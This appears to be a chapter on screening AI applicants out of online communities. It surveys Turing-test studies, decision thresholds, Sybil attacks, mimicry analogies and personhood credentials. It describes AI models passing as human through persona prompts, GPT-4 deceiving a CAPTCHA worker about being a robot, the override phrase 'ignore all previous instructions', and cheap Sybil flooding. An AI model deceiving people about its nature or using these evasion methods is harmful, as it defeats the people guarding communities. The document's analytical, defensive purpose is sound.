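Limiting how much anyone can do at once reduces the gain from waiting to deceive. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, if all periods count the same, a sender facing a coarse receiver does best to lie immediately. But the deceptive tactic becomes more profitable than an immediate lie once the fifth period counts only about 1.34 times as much as the others. To remove the reason to wait, a server that limits how many messages new members can send would therefore have to apply nearly the same limit to old members, even trusted ones.

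## How well people tell AI from humans in experiments

Most error rates in the examples so far are invented. Experiments with human judges provide measured rates, although the judges were mostly players, students and paid volunteers rather than moderators.

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these experiments, an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Players chatted anonymously for two minutes with another player or an AI and then guessed which it was. They had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. Each bot had a persona, such as a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who never used capital letters. Some bots knew the local news, and some left the chat if a player offended them. Players won nothing for a correct guess and saw only a running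 count of their correct guesses.

Players correctly judged whether their partner was a human or a bot in 68 per cent of all games, including 73 per cent of those with a human partner and 60 per cent of those with a bot. The overall figure depends partly on the share of partners who were human, which these percentages imply was roughly six in ten. If half had been human, the same players would have scored 66.5 per cent.

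### What such a judge is worth at a gate

A gatekeeper who judged as well as these players would admit 40 per cent of AIs and refuse 27 per cent of humans. A verdict of "human" would then be about 1.8 times as likely for a human as for an AI (0.73/0.40), and a verdict of "AI" would be 0.45 times as likely (0.27/0.60).

With b = 1 and d = 4, these verdicts affect the decision only if the prior p is between about 0.69 and 0.90. Below that range the gatekeeper should refuse even applicants who seem human, and above it the gatekeeper should admit even those who seem to be AIs. At p = 0.8, 1,000 applicants include 800 humans and 200 AIs, and the gatekeeper admits 584 of the humans and 80 of the AIs. The gain is 584 − (4 × 80) = 264, or 0.26 per applicant, compared with zero without a judge. At p = 0.5, following the verdicts would lose 0.44 per applicant, so the gatekeeper should refuse everyone.

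Several judges could do better than one. If three of them question each applicant separately and all must say "human", the likelihood ratio is 1.825³, or about 6.1, which is high enough for the gatekeeper to open the gate at p = 0.5. The gatekeeper would admit 39 per cent of the humans and 6 per cent of the AIs, and earn about 0.07 per applicant. This assumes the judges make their mistakes independently. If the same slang fools all three, the second and third opinions add little.

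### Five-minute conversations and transcripts

GPT-4 was harder to detect in a more controlled test. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A fifth of them acted as human witnesses and were told to persuade their questioners that they were human. Each of the others spent five minutes questioning one witness, which was a human, GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The instructions to GPT-4 described a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously.

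Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and the human witnesses in 67 per cent. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because its score didn't differ significantly from chance, while ELIZA's did, but GPT-4 still scored below the human witnesses. Some discussions set the pass mark at 30 per cent, based on Turing's forecast about five minutes of questioning, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that he made this forecast separately from his criterion. A gatekeeper needs only the shares of humans and AIs that a judge would accept, not a pass mark.

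The interrogators also seem to have overestimated how many witnesses were human. Only about a quarter were, yet interrogators said "human" in almost half of the games. A "human" verdict was therefore right only about 35 per cent of the time. A moderator who kept assuming that most applicants were human after a surge of bots would make the same mistake.

In everyday life, people often read a conversation without being able to ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students each judge 50 of 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The students were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the people who had asked the questions. Some of that gap may exist because the two groups came from different populations. The students still recognised ELIZA 85 per cent of the time, but they judged the most convincing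 version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people. GPT-4 was even less accurate than the students when it judged the same transcripts.

The table shows what a gatekeeper could learn from these verdicts. "Accepted" means that the judge said "human", and the ratios are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge and AI | Humans accepted | AIs accepted | Ratio after "human" | Ratio after "AI" |
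|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game players, various bots | 73% | 40% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Five-minute interrogators, ELIZA | 67% | 22% | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| Five-minute interrogators, GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Students with transcripts, best GPT-4 version | 58% | 78% | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 with transcripts, best GPT-4 version | 35% | 71% | 0.49 | 2.2 |

Against GPT-4, the five-minute interrogators' verdict would affect the gatekeeper's decision only for priors between about 0.76 and 0.85. In the last two rows, a verdict of "human" is evidence that the witness is an AI. A gatekeeper who knew this could reverse the verdicts, as with the detector that paraphrasing fooled. But reversing them would fail against ELIZA, because these judges usually recognised it as an AI, and an operator could defeat the strategy by making the AI seem less stereotypically human.

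### Choosing between a human and an AI

In Turing's three-player game, the judge can compare a machine directly with a person, which should make the machine easier to identify. Judges in earlier three-player tests picked out older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Newer models did much better in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant was an interrogator in four rounds and a witness in four. The interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with two witnesses, a human and an AI, on a split screen, then had to say which was human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

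All the language models were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also received the instructions given to human participants and some recent news. Some models received an extra "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human.

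| AI | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do statistically significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen conclude that even strong models could not easily work out which behaviour would seem human. They don't think this undermines the result, since an operator could also train a model to behave that way without a prompt. The relevant measure for a gatekeeper is how well the AI performs with the best prompt its operator can find.

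GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent also means that it was distinguishable from the human witnesses, because an interrogator who always chose the witness who seemed less human would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The formula that Sadasivan and colleagues use gives a total variation distance of at least about 0.27 between the human and AI conversations. The interrogators could have used this difference but misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

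These scores don't directly give a gatekeeper's error rates, because in the three-player game each AI chosen also meant a human rejected.

*The Turing Game*, by Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, describes a game in which two humans must work together to identify the machine among three players (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Each human knows that one of the other two players is human and wants the same result, so both benefit from making themselves recognisable as human. Human applicants at a gate also want to be recognised, but they usually gain nothing by exposing the AI next to them in the queue.

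### Longer games and newer models

Because five minutes may be too short for a judge to find small differences, Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 new Prolific participants, who could not end a game early. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages per conversation. With the persona prompt, OpenAI's newer GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent. ELIZA won 17 per cent.

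GPT-5 scored well below GPT-4.5's 76 per cent in the shorter Prolific study, but because the models differ, we can't tell how much the extra time contributed. LLaMa was in both studies and scored nine percentage points lower in the longer one, though this could be chance. In the five-minute studies, interrogators who spent longer were better at identifying LLaMa, but in the 15-minute version the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. A gatekeeper who gathers evidence efficiently should improve with every answer, so these interrogators probably spent much of the extra time on questions that revealed little.

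Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to do better in Finnish than in English, because models have seen less Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Thirty-six judges completed a three-player test against ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. At least three times, each judge put the same question to a human and the AI and compared their answers. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count either way.

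This was no better than chance, contrary to the researchers' registered prediction, but the sample was small, and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35 to about 68 per cent. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, yet judges asked a median of only five questions because everyone was also answering someone else's questions. The results therefore don't show how well judges would do with an hour of close questioning. The software also helped the AI by instructing it to match the length of the human's answer, so judges couldn't use length as a clue.

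The researchers described the experiment to a model and asked it to suggest a prompt for the AI's persona, rather than writing one themselves. It recommended short answers, small hesitations, some inconsistency and no lists. This casts some doubt on the idea that models need a person to tell them how to seem human, although the two studies used different models and languages.

Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) picked out the human group discussion 61 per cent of the time, and longer discussions made no significant difference. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 72.8 per cent of the time. Nine AI judges averaged 45.3 per cent, and the best reached 62.8 per cent. Several of the AI judges classified most dialogues as human. A judge that calls everyone human is always right about humans, but its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it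 gives no evidence about whether a speaker is human.

### Which questions and cues help

Judges mostly use conversation and style to decide. In the five-minute three-player games, they made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 per cent, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language, such as a typing error, or how the conversation flowed.

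An AI can copy these cues. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments of individual questions. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one case, the AI advised its ten-year-old self in relaxed, slightly ungrammatical Finnish not to worry about other people's opinions. The human wrote in full sentences about taking up exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the AI for the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb.

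This is close to what Gans calls a capability inversion. When judges noticed colloquial language, it usually came from the AI, so it was evidence of an AI. But judges could use this only if they knew it, and half of them used language as their first clue. Segersven and Henttonen add that language had been the most reliable clue in earlier studies in which humans tried to pass as members of groups they didn't belong to. A person who pretends to belong usually gets the local way of speaking wrong, but a language model may make other kinds of mistakes before it gets the language wrong.

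*Human or Not?* is large enough to compare the results players got with different approaches. The ratios in the last column are again calculated from the published rates.

| The judge | Humans accepted | AIs accepted | Ratio after "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 40% | 1.8 |
| Talked about social media trends | 80% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Was very polite | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76% | 36% | 2.1 |
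| Asked for something AIs usually refuse | 75% | 35% | 2.1 |

Talking about trends made players better at recognising humans, but it also made them more likely to accept a bot, because almost any answer on the subject seemed human. Their verdicts were therefore no more reliable than before. Players who were rude or made forbidden requests did a little better, but their ratio of 2.1 is only about half of what a gatekeeper needs at p = 0.5. These players chose their own approach, so they may already have been better judges. An operator can also use a model that doesn't refuse forbidden requests.

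Applicants can also use rudeness to signal that they are human. Jannai and colleagues found that players recognised rude or vulgar humans 86.7 per cent of the time, but took vulgar bots for human 47.9 per cent of the time. Players were still about 1.8 times as likely to judge the humans human as the bots. Rudeness helps humans avoid being wrongly refused, but it also helps bots get in, so rewarding it would mainly make the community ruder.

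Questions that help interrogators in one test may not help in a later one. In the 2024 two-player test, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths were right 78 per cent of the time. In the later three-player test, questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer them easily because their training text is full of descriptions of experiences such as love and the feel of wind on the face. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used "jailbreaks", messages meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators did this, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways.

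Questions about local knowledge may stay useful for longer. The undergraduates could ask their fellow students about campus slang and places to eat, and they were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, although they still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than their classmates. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an AI could use the slang and get the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A moderator of a specialised community could ask about such things, especially if the answers aren't already online.

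Neither the interrogators' knowledge of language models nor their use of chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy in Jones and Bergen's studies. These were self-reports from ordinary participants, so they are weak evidence about trained experts. Practice may help more than familiarity with AI. The students in Rathi and colleagues' study became more accurate as they read more transcripts, even though nobody told them whether they were right. Many stopped looking for formal writing and started to treat forced slang as a sign of an AI.

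### When being taken for human pays

An AI may also benefit from passing as human after it has been admitted. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. In a single round, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others.

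Participants cooperated more with bots than with humans when they thought the bots were human, but not when they knew they were playing a bot. They remained biased against known bots even after a bot had repeatedly cooperated with them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) offers a possible explanation. People in its experiments expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but were less willing to cooperate in return.

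People's reluctance to cooperate with bots makes it harder to persuade AIs to declare themselves. In the earlier example, where the detector missed 30 per cent of AIs, labelled access had to be worth more than 0.3 of full access before AIs would prefer it to posing as human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labelled access would be worth 0.35 if people treated labelled and unlabelled accounts alike, but their reluctance reduces its value by a fifth, to 0.28. AIs then have a reason to pose again. This applies even to an AI that means no harm, such as one that arranges exchanges between members, because its operator may find that people cooperate better when they don't know what it is.

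### Judges with little to lose

Judges in these studies lost little if they were wrong. The game's players saw their scores fall slightly, the students received course credit, and the Finnish participants had a chance in a raffle. A moderator who has to deal with any spam bot they let in has more at stake, and might ask better questions or think longer about the answers. Jones and Bergen suggest future research on incentives, expert judges, practice with feedback, and tests of an hour or more.

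Higher stakes would also change which verdicts lead to admission. In the two-player test, interrogators who took GPT-4 for human were on average 73 per cent confident. If that confidence reflected their posteriors, a gatekeeper with d = 4, whose threshold is 0.8, would refuse an applicant at that average. The gatekeeper would also refuse many humans, since these interrogators could hardly tell humans from GPT-4.

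The human witnesses also had little at stake. Some players of *Human or Not?* imitated AIs, often by beginning a message with "As an AI language model". Human applicants at a gate would try harder to seem human, which should reduce false refusals. They may also start to copy the behaviour that judges expect of humans, which AIs can copy too.

Suspicion probably made the judges more accurate than people are in daily life. They knew an AI might be present and had no task except to find it. The worker who helped GPT-4 with a CAPTCHA had a job to do and accepted its denial that it was a robot. A moderator who reads applications after a day's work may be somewhere in between, since they know bots apply but have other things to do.

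The AIs in these experiments mostly followed a fixed prompt and could not learn from each refusal, whereas an operator can send thousands of applications and keep the version that gets in most often. An experiment closer to an access game would let the operator revise the AI between rounds, pay witnesses for getting in, and pay judges 1 unit for each human they admit but charge them 4 units for each AI.

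## Many applicants and a changing share of AIs

So far the prior has been fixed, but AI operators change it by choosing how many applications to send. Suppose 900 humans apply, b = 1, d = 4, and the gatekeeper relies on the prior alone (the applicant numbers and payoffs here are invented). Admitting everybody gains 900 from the humans and loses 4 for each AI. The gatekeeper therefore gains 500 if 100 AIs apply, 100 if 200 apply, and nothing if 225 apply, when the share of humans is 900 out of 1,125, which equals the admission threshold of 0.8. If a 226th AI applies, the gatekeeper refuses everybody.

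The gatekeeper's losses build up gradually, but the humans lose nothing until the 226th AI arrives, and then all 900 are shut out.

### How one actor can close the gate

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate identities. An actor can close this gate alone with 226 identities, or with 26 if 200 other AIs are already applying. At one cent each, 226 identities cost $2.26. If access is worth $2 to each person, the humans together lose $1,800.

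A single operator who wants access would stop at 225 AIs, since all of them get in and one more would keep them all out. Separate operators would not stop there, just as they would not keep to a posing rule. If the gatekeeper admitted everybody, they would keep adding AIs past 225. If the gatekeeper refused everybody, no AI would apply, and the gatekeeper would do better to start admitting applicants again. In equilibrium, exactly 225 AIs apply and the gatekeeper admits one applicant in 200 at random. An application is then worth $2/200, or one cent, which is what it costs to send.

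Only four or five of the 900 humans get in, even if they all apply, and anyone who would spend more than a cent's worth of time on the form would do better not to apply. If each AI application cost 50 cents instead, the gatekeeper would admit a quarter of the applicants, including 225 humans. The gatekeeper earns nothing in either case, so all the benefit of making identities more expensive goes to the humans.

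A gatekeeper who can read the applications can treat applicants differently, but extra AIs still harm humans. Suppose a moderator scores each application from 0 to 1. For any cutoff c, a share c² of humans score below it and a share (1 − c)² of AIs score above it. A score of c then has a likelihood ratio of c/(1 − c). With n AIs and 900 humans, the ratio needed for admission is 4n/900, or n/225.

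| AIs applying | Ratio needed | Humans refused | AIs admitted | Gatekeeper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 85 | 48 | 623 |
| 225 | 1 | 225 | 56 | 450 |
| 450 | 2 | 400 | 50 | 300 |
| 900 | 4 | 576 | 36 | 180 |

As the number of AIs rises from 100 to 225, slightly more than one human loses a place for each AI added, even if the moderator refuses that AI. Adding AIs also lowers each AI's chance of getting in, from 48 per cent in the first row to 4 per cent in the last. Beyond 225 AIs, even the total number of AIs admitted falls.

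### Mimics and the animals they copy

Biologists have long studied imitators that do worse as they become more common. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal (the mimic) looks like a toxic or dangerous one (the model), so predators leave it alone. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020) point out in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* that the mimic harms both the predator, which misses a meal, and the model, whose warning becomes less reliable. At the gate, humans are the models, AIs are the mimics, and admission corresponds to being left alone.

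Mimicry works less well as mimics become more common relative to models, so a species may not end up with mimics only. According to *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a species can contain both mimics and non-mimics if the two do equally well before the mimics have taken over. In *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019) examined whether the number of models limits the number of mimics in a butterfly on several Japanese islands.

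Casey, Massey and Mishra simulated how such populations change. Each prey animal has a signal, such as its markings, and each predator avoids prey whose signals are close enough to a reference point. Successful strategies spread within each population, and random mutations introduce new ones.

- With only toxic prey and predators, a shared warning signal develops and lasts, because both sides benefit from it.
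- With only harmless prey and predators, the prey keep moving towards whatever signal the predators avoid, and the predators keep changing what they avoid.
- With both kinds of prey, a warning signal develops, mimics copy it, and the predators gain less and less from respecting it. Eventually a predator that ignores the signal does better than the rest, its behaviour spreads, and the cycle starts again.

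The researchers suggest that predators may stop respecting the signal once the number of mimics passes a threshold. In the example with 900 humans, that threshold is 225. They also compare the cycle to governments adding new markings to banknotes once counterfeiters have learned to copy the old ones.

The same paper proposes defining artificial intelligence by whether imitators can maintain an informative and stable pooling equilibrium in a society of humans. Oddly, whether a program met this definition at the gate could depend on the number of copies, since 225 could satisfy the stability condition when 226 could not.

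*Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* discusses the "relaxed selection" hypothesis, which holds that the pressure to mimic more accurately weakens as predators lose more by mistakenly attacking the model, the harmful species being mimicked. Similarly, in the access game, a gatekeeper who loses a great deal by refusing a human has a low admission threshold, so a crude imitation may be enough.

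The comparison with mimicry fails when the predator or gatekeeper has alternatives. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* argues that when predators have plenty of other prey, mimics may weaken the model's protection much less, because predators don't need to find out which brightly marked animals are edible and leave them all alone. A gatekeeper who can find members elsewhere, for example by invitation, also has less reason to examine a queue of doubtful applicants, but ignoring the queue means refusing everyone in it, including the humans.

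AIs can also multiply faster than butterflies. A butterfly that fails to fool a predator dies, and successful mimics take generations to become common. An operator loses perhaps a cent when a gatekeeper refuses an application, and can send ten thousand copies of a successful application the same day. The number of AI applicants can therefore grow far past the point where imitation is no longer profitable before anyone has reason to cut back.

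### Guards that change their standards

Honeybees guard the entrance to their nest against bees from other colonies that come to steal honey. Like a human gatekeeper, the guards can admit an intruder or turn away a nest-mate by mistake, because the two can smell alike. In 1989, the biologist H. Kern Reeve published a set of models of how strict an animal should be in such situations. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, explain that the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of visitor and on the consequences of accepting or rejecting it. The same quantities determine the ratio (d/b) × (1 − p)/p in the access game. A guard should become stricter when intruders are more common or do more damage, and more lenient when turning away a nest-mate does more harm.

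Honeybee guards behave roughly this way. When nectar is more plentiful and robbery does less harm, they accept more nest-mates and also more strangers. Predators in areas with many venomous coral snakes are less likely to attack a harmless snake that only partly resembles one, much as a gatekeeper who expects most applicants to be human admits an AI that imitates people poorly.

Scharf and colleagues reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's models. Forty-five of the papers derived a hypothesis from the models, and about four in five of those found what the models predicted. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because Reeve co-wrote the review, most of the predictions came from one of the six models, and the review counted papers rather than doing a formal meta-analysis.

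The models predict that paper wasps whose nests have been invaded by a parasitic species will become stricter, since they meet more strangers. Instead, the wasps more often accepted strangers and more often rejected nestmates. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may interfere with the wasps' ability to tell visitors apart, and that the models should allow for such manipulation. An AI that adds fake samples to a server's record of human writing may similarly make it harder for a gatekeeper to tell humans from AIs.

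Bad imitations can make animals more suspicious of good ones. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of marshbirds, and some of the eggs look like the marshbirds' own. When the risk seems high, marshbirds reject these lookalikes more often if the nest also contains obviously different cowbird eggs. Crude spam bots might likewise make it harder for both skilful AIs and the humans they imitate to get in.

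Scharf and colleagues also suggest that an animal may revise its threshold after each encounter, so that a chance run of intruders makes it stricter. If a gatekeeper with a short record of applicants did the same, a few AIs could be enough to make it shut people out. Suppose a moderator estimates the prior from the last ten applicants, nine humans and one AI, and adds each new applicant to the record. After two obvious bots in a row, the estimate falls to 9/12, or 0.75, and the moderator refuses everyone who offers no further evidence. With a record of 90 humans and 10 AIs, it would take 13 bots in a row to have the same effect.

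The moderator can easily refuse obvious bots one by one, but then needs to estimate how many of the remaining applicants are disguised AIs. A wave of obvious bots is evidence of more disguised AIs only if the two tend to arrive together, for example because the same operators send both.

### When liars and believers copy their peers

Operators and gatekeepers also learn from one another's results. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) study what happens when deceivers copy successful deceivers and their targets copy successful targets. Their game has N senders and N receivers, who never change roles. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if they end up with the right result, and otherwise the sender wins.

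A sender gains g for winning and loses l for losing, and the sum S = g + l is the sender's stake. If a share y of receivers are believers, lying earns gy − l(1 − y) on average and telling the truth earns g(1 − y) − ly. The difference is S(2y − 1), so lying earns more on average when more than half of the receivers are believers. Receivers, whose stake is R, do better on average by disbelieving when the share of liars, x, is more than half.

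In very large populations, the shares follow what are known as replicator equations, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average for its role. Apart from a common factor that sets the speed, they are

dx/dt = S x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −R y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

These equations produce endless cycles. When most receivers are believers, liars multiply. Disbelievers then multiply until telling the truth works better than lying. Once most senders tell the truth, believing works better again. If both shares are exactly one half, they stay there, but populations that start with other shares never settle at that point. The size of the swings depends only on the starting shares and the ratio of the stakes. For example, if the stakes are equal and both shares start at 60 per cent, each swings between 36 and 64 per cent.

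Finite populations behave differently because chance affects them. In the simulations, a randomly chosen player compares its payoff from one round with that of a random player in the same role, and may copy the other player's strategy if it earned more. Players in the role with the larger stake always copy the more successful strategy. Players in the other role copy it with a probability equal to the smaller stake divided by the larger, so their strategies change more slowly.

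Eventually, one strategy dies out by chance, usually in the faster role. If the liars disappear first, believing is always right, so believers take over and the receivers win every round from then on. If the disbelievers disappear first, liars take over and the senders win. The slower role therefore tends to win, because it can still adapt to an opponent that has only one strategy left. As the populations grow, the outcome becomes certain on either side of a sharp threshold at R = S. Receivers win if the senders have more at stake, and senders win if the receivers have more at stake. With equal stakes, each side wins half the time.

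The two results are consistent because they describe different time spans. With 1,000 players in each role, the simulations follow the predicted path closely for about one cycle and then drift away from it. The average time until players in both roles have settled on one strategy grows only in proportion to N, so they settle quickly for a model of this kind.

Vieira and Fontanari also find that the rarer strategy in the slower role can have an advantage. If only 10 per cent of receivers start as believers and the senders change much faster than the receivers, honesty works better than lying because there are so many disbelievers. Liars die out, and believers then take over. The effect fades slowly as the populations grow.

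The game fits the gate better if the two strategies are styles of writing rather than lying and telling the truth, because an AI that admits to being one can hardly hope that the gatekeeper will believe it is human. An AI can write formally or in slang, and the gatekeeper can treat either style as the sign of an AI. The students who judged Turing test transcripts switched from looking for formal writing to being suspicious of forced slang.

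AI operators can probably change their methods faster than volunteer moderators can. This may not give the gatekeeper the advantage that the threshold result seems to imply, because a strategy that dies out in the simulations can never return, whereas an operator can save an old prompt and reuse it once gatekeepers have stopped looking for it. Reuse matters because, in Vieira and Fontanari's equations, a population of truth-tellers and believers is unstable, and even a few liars would spread through it.

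The other reason is that the stakes affect the outcome only because players are more likely to copy a large improvement than a small one. Software can copy any improvement at once, however little is at stake, so we can't tell from the stakes of operators and gatekeepers which side will change faster. For the same reason, the paper's closing suggestion that high-stakes deception tends to fail in the long run is hard to apply to AIs.

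### Sybil attacks in a network of peers

Some networks have no single gatekeeper. In a wireless ad hoc network, which rescue workers might set up after a disaster, devices pass on one another's messages and each has to decide which of the others to trust. Casey, Memarmoshrefi and colleagues, in *Identity Deception and Game Deterrence via Signaling Games*, model Sybil attacks on such a network as a repeated signalling game. A sender, which may be cooperative or deceptive, offers a proof of identity or doesn't. The receiver either trusts the sender or challenges it to provide better proof. The simulations use these payoffs:

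| Sender's type | Receiver trusts | Receiver challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | both gain 0.5 | sender gets 0, receiver loses 0.5 |
| Deceptive | sender gains 4, receiver loses 4 | sender loses 4, receiver loses 0.5 |

With these numbers, a receiver should trust a sender whose probability of being cooperative is at least 3.5/4.5, or 0.78, almost the same as the gatekeeper's threshold. In a single round, deception has a higher payoff than cooperation if receivers trust more than about 53 per cent of the time, so a network in which everybody trusts everybody is easy to exploit.

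The proof of identity is modelled on the chemical profile ants use to recognise members of their colony. Each device holds a limited amount of "keying material", digital coins that expire and can't be copied. Devices exchange small amounts when they trust each other, and a sender that is challenged loses the coins it offered. An actor with several identities must collect more coins or divide the same ones among them, so repeated challenges should eventually expose the false identities. Honest devices can run out too. *Deception, Identity, and Security*, a later article on the model, mentions a cooperative sender that can no longer prove its identity because suspicious receivers have challenged it too often.

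Each device chooses its next action using a small set of rules based on what has already happened, such as trusting a sender until it fails a challenge. After each generation of encounters, devices replace their strategies, favouring those that earned more, and random changes create new ones. Casey and colleagues simulated 800 devices over 400 generations, starting with no deception, and compared two ways of sharing information.

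In one system, every device can adopt any successful strategy, honest or deceptive. This led to what the researchers call a "race to the bottom", with widespread deception and little value for the network. In the other, the devices share a database of honest strategies and their results. Deceivers have to find better deceptions by random change, and return to an honest strategy from the database if they earn less than the cooperative average. Deception never stayed established for long in this system. *Deception, Identity, and Security* concludes that managing identities may depend more on how the participants share what they learn than on near-perfect recognition.

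This conclusion depends on an assumption that fits AI applicants poorly. In the second system, a deception that works stays with the device that discovered it, because honest devices won't adopt it even when it earns more, and deceivers don't share it. An operator that finds a prompt that gets past a gatekeeper can give it to all its AIs within minutes and sell it to other operators, which is closer to the first system. Gatekeepers can still share which checks work, although operators may learn from the same information.

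The same article also acknowledges that an agent that doesn't care about its payoff could stay in the network indefinitely and keep attacking. The actor who spends $2.26 to keep 900 people out is similar, because losing all 226 identities would not be a deterrent. Coins would help more against this actor than a test of ability would. An AI that has learned to pass a test can pass it 226 times for little more than the cost of computing, but if every identity needs its own coins, the total cost rises in proportion to the number of identities.

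## Credentials, disclosure rules and the limits of verification

Slang, a solved puzzle and a story about a summer job are signs that an applicant may be human. Before trusting a sign, a gatekeeper has to judge whether humans usually show it and whether an AI trying to get in could show it too. In the Finnish test, humans usually used colloquial language, but an AI could use it too.

A credential differs from behavioral signs because somebody else has already done the checking. The gatekeeper checks whether a trusted issuer examined a person and gave them this credential, rather than judging how the applicant behaves, so an AI gains nothing by writing more like a human. The gatekeeper still has to consider whether somebody deceived the issuer and whether the applicant is the person who received the credential.

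Let u be the share of human applicants who show a valid credential, and s the share of AIs that do. The credential's likelihood ratio is u/s. In an invented example where 60 per cent of humans and 15 per cent of AIs show one, the ratio is 4, which is just enough to justify admission when p = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 4. False enrolment, theft, purchase and a corrupt issuer all raise s.

### How a personhood credential works

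In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. It relies on AIs being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography.

1. A person enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity. The issuer checks that they are real and haven't enrolled before, using an official document, a biometric such as an iris scan, or the word of people who have already enrolled.
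2. The person gets a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers. They keep the private key secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. Each person may add only one.
3. At the gate, the person's device proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which. This is a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The device also computes a number, called a nullifier, from the credential and the name of the service. The same credential always gives the same number at one service, so the gatekeeper notices a second registration. Two services can't match their numbers to find out that they share a member.
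5. The credential expires after a fixed time, or the issuer checks regularly that the original holder still has it.

A gatekeeper who bans a member can store the nullifier and refuse that credential in future. Cancelling a credential is harder for an issuer that kept no record of who holds which key, because it can't tell which key to remove when somebody loses a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry periods so that a lost credential soon becomes useless.

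Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody depends on a single one. A person could then open three accounts at a service that accepts three issuers. Adler and colleagues consider this tolerable because three is far fewer than 100.

### What exists in late 2026

The largest system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which enrols people with a device called the Orb. According to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code, and checks that the code is new. It then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies.

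World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports about 17.9 million people in April 2026. It also says that Zoom planned to use World's credential against deepfakes in video calls, that Docusign was testing it for signatures, and that Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States. Reddit's chief operating officer has suggested that some proof of being human may become inevitable, according to Fortune (2026).

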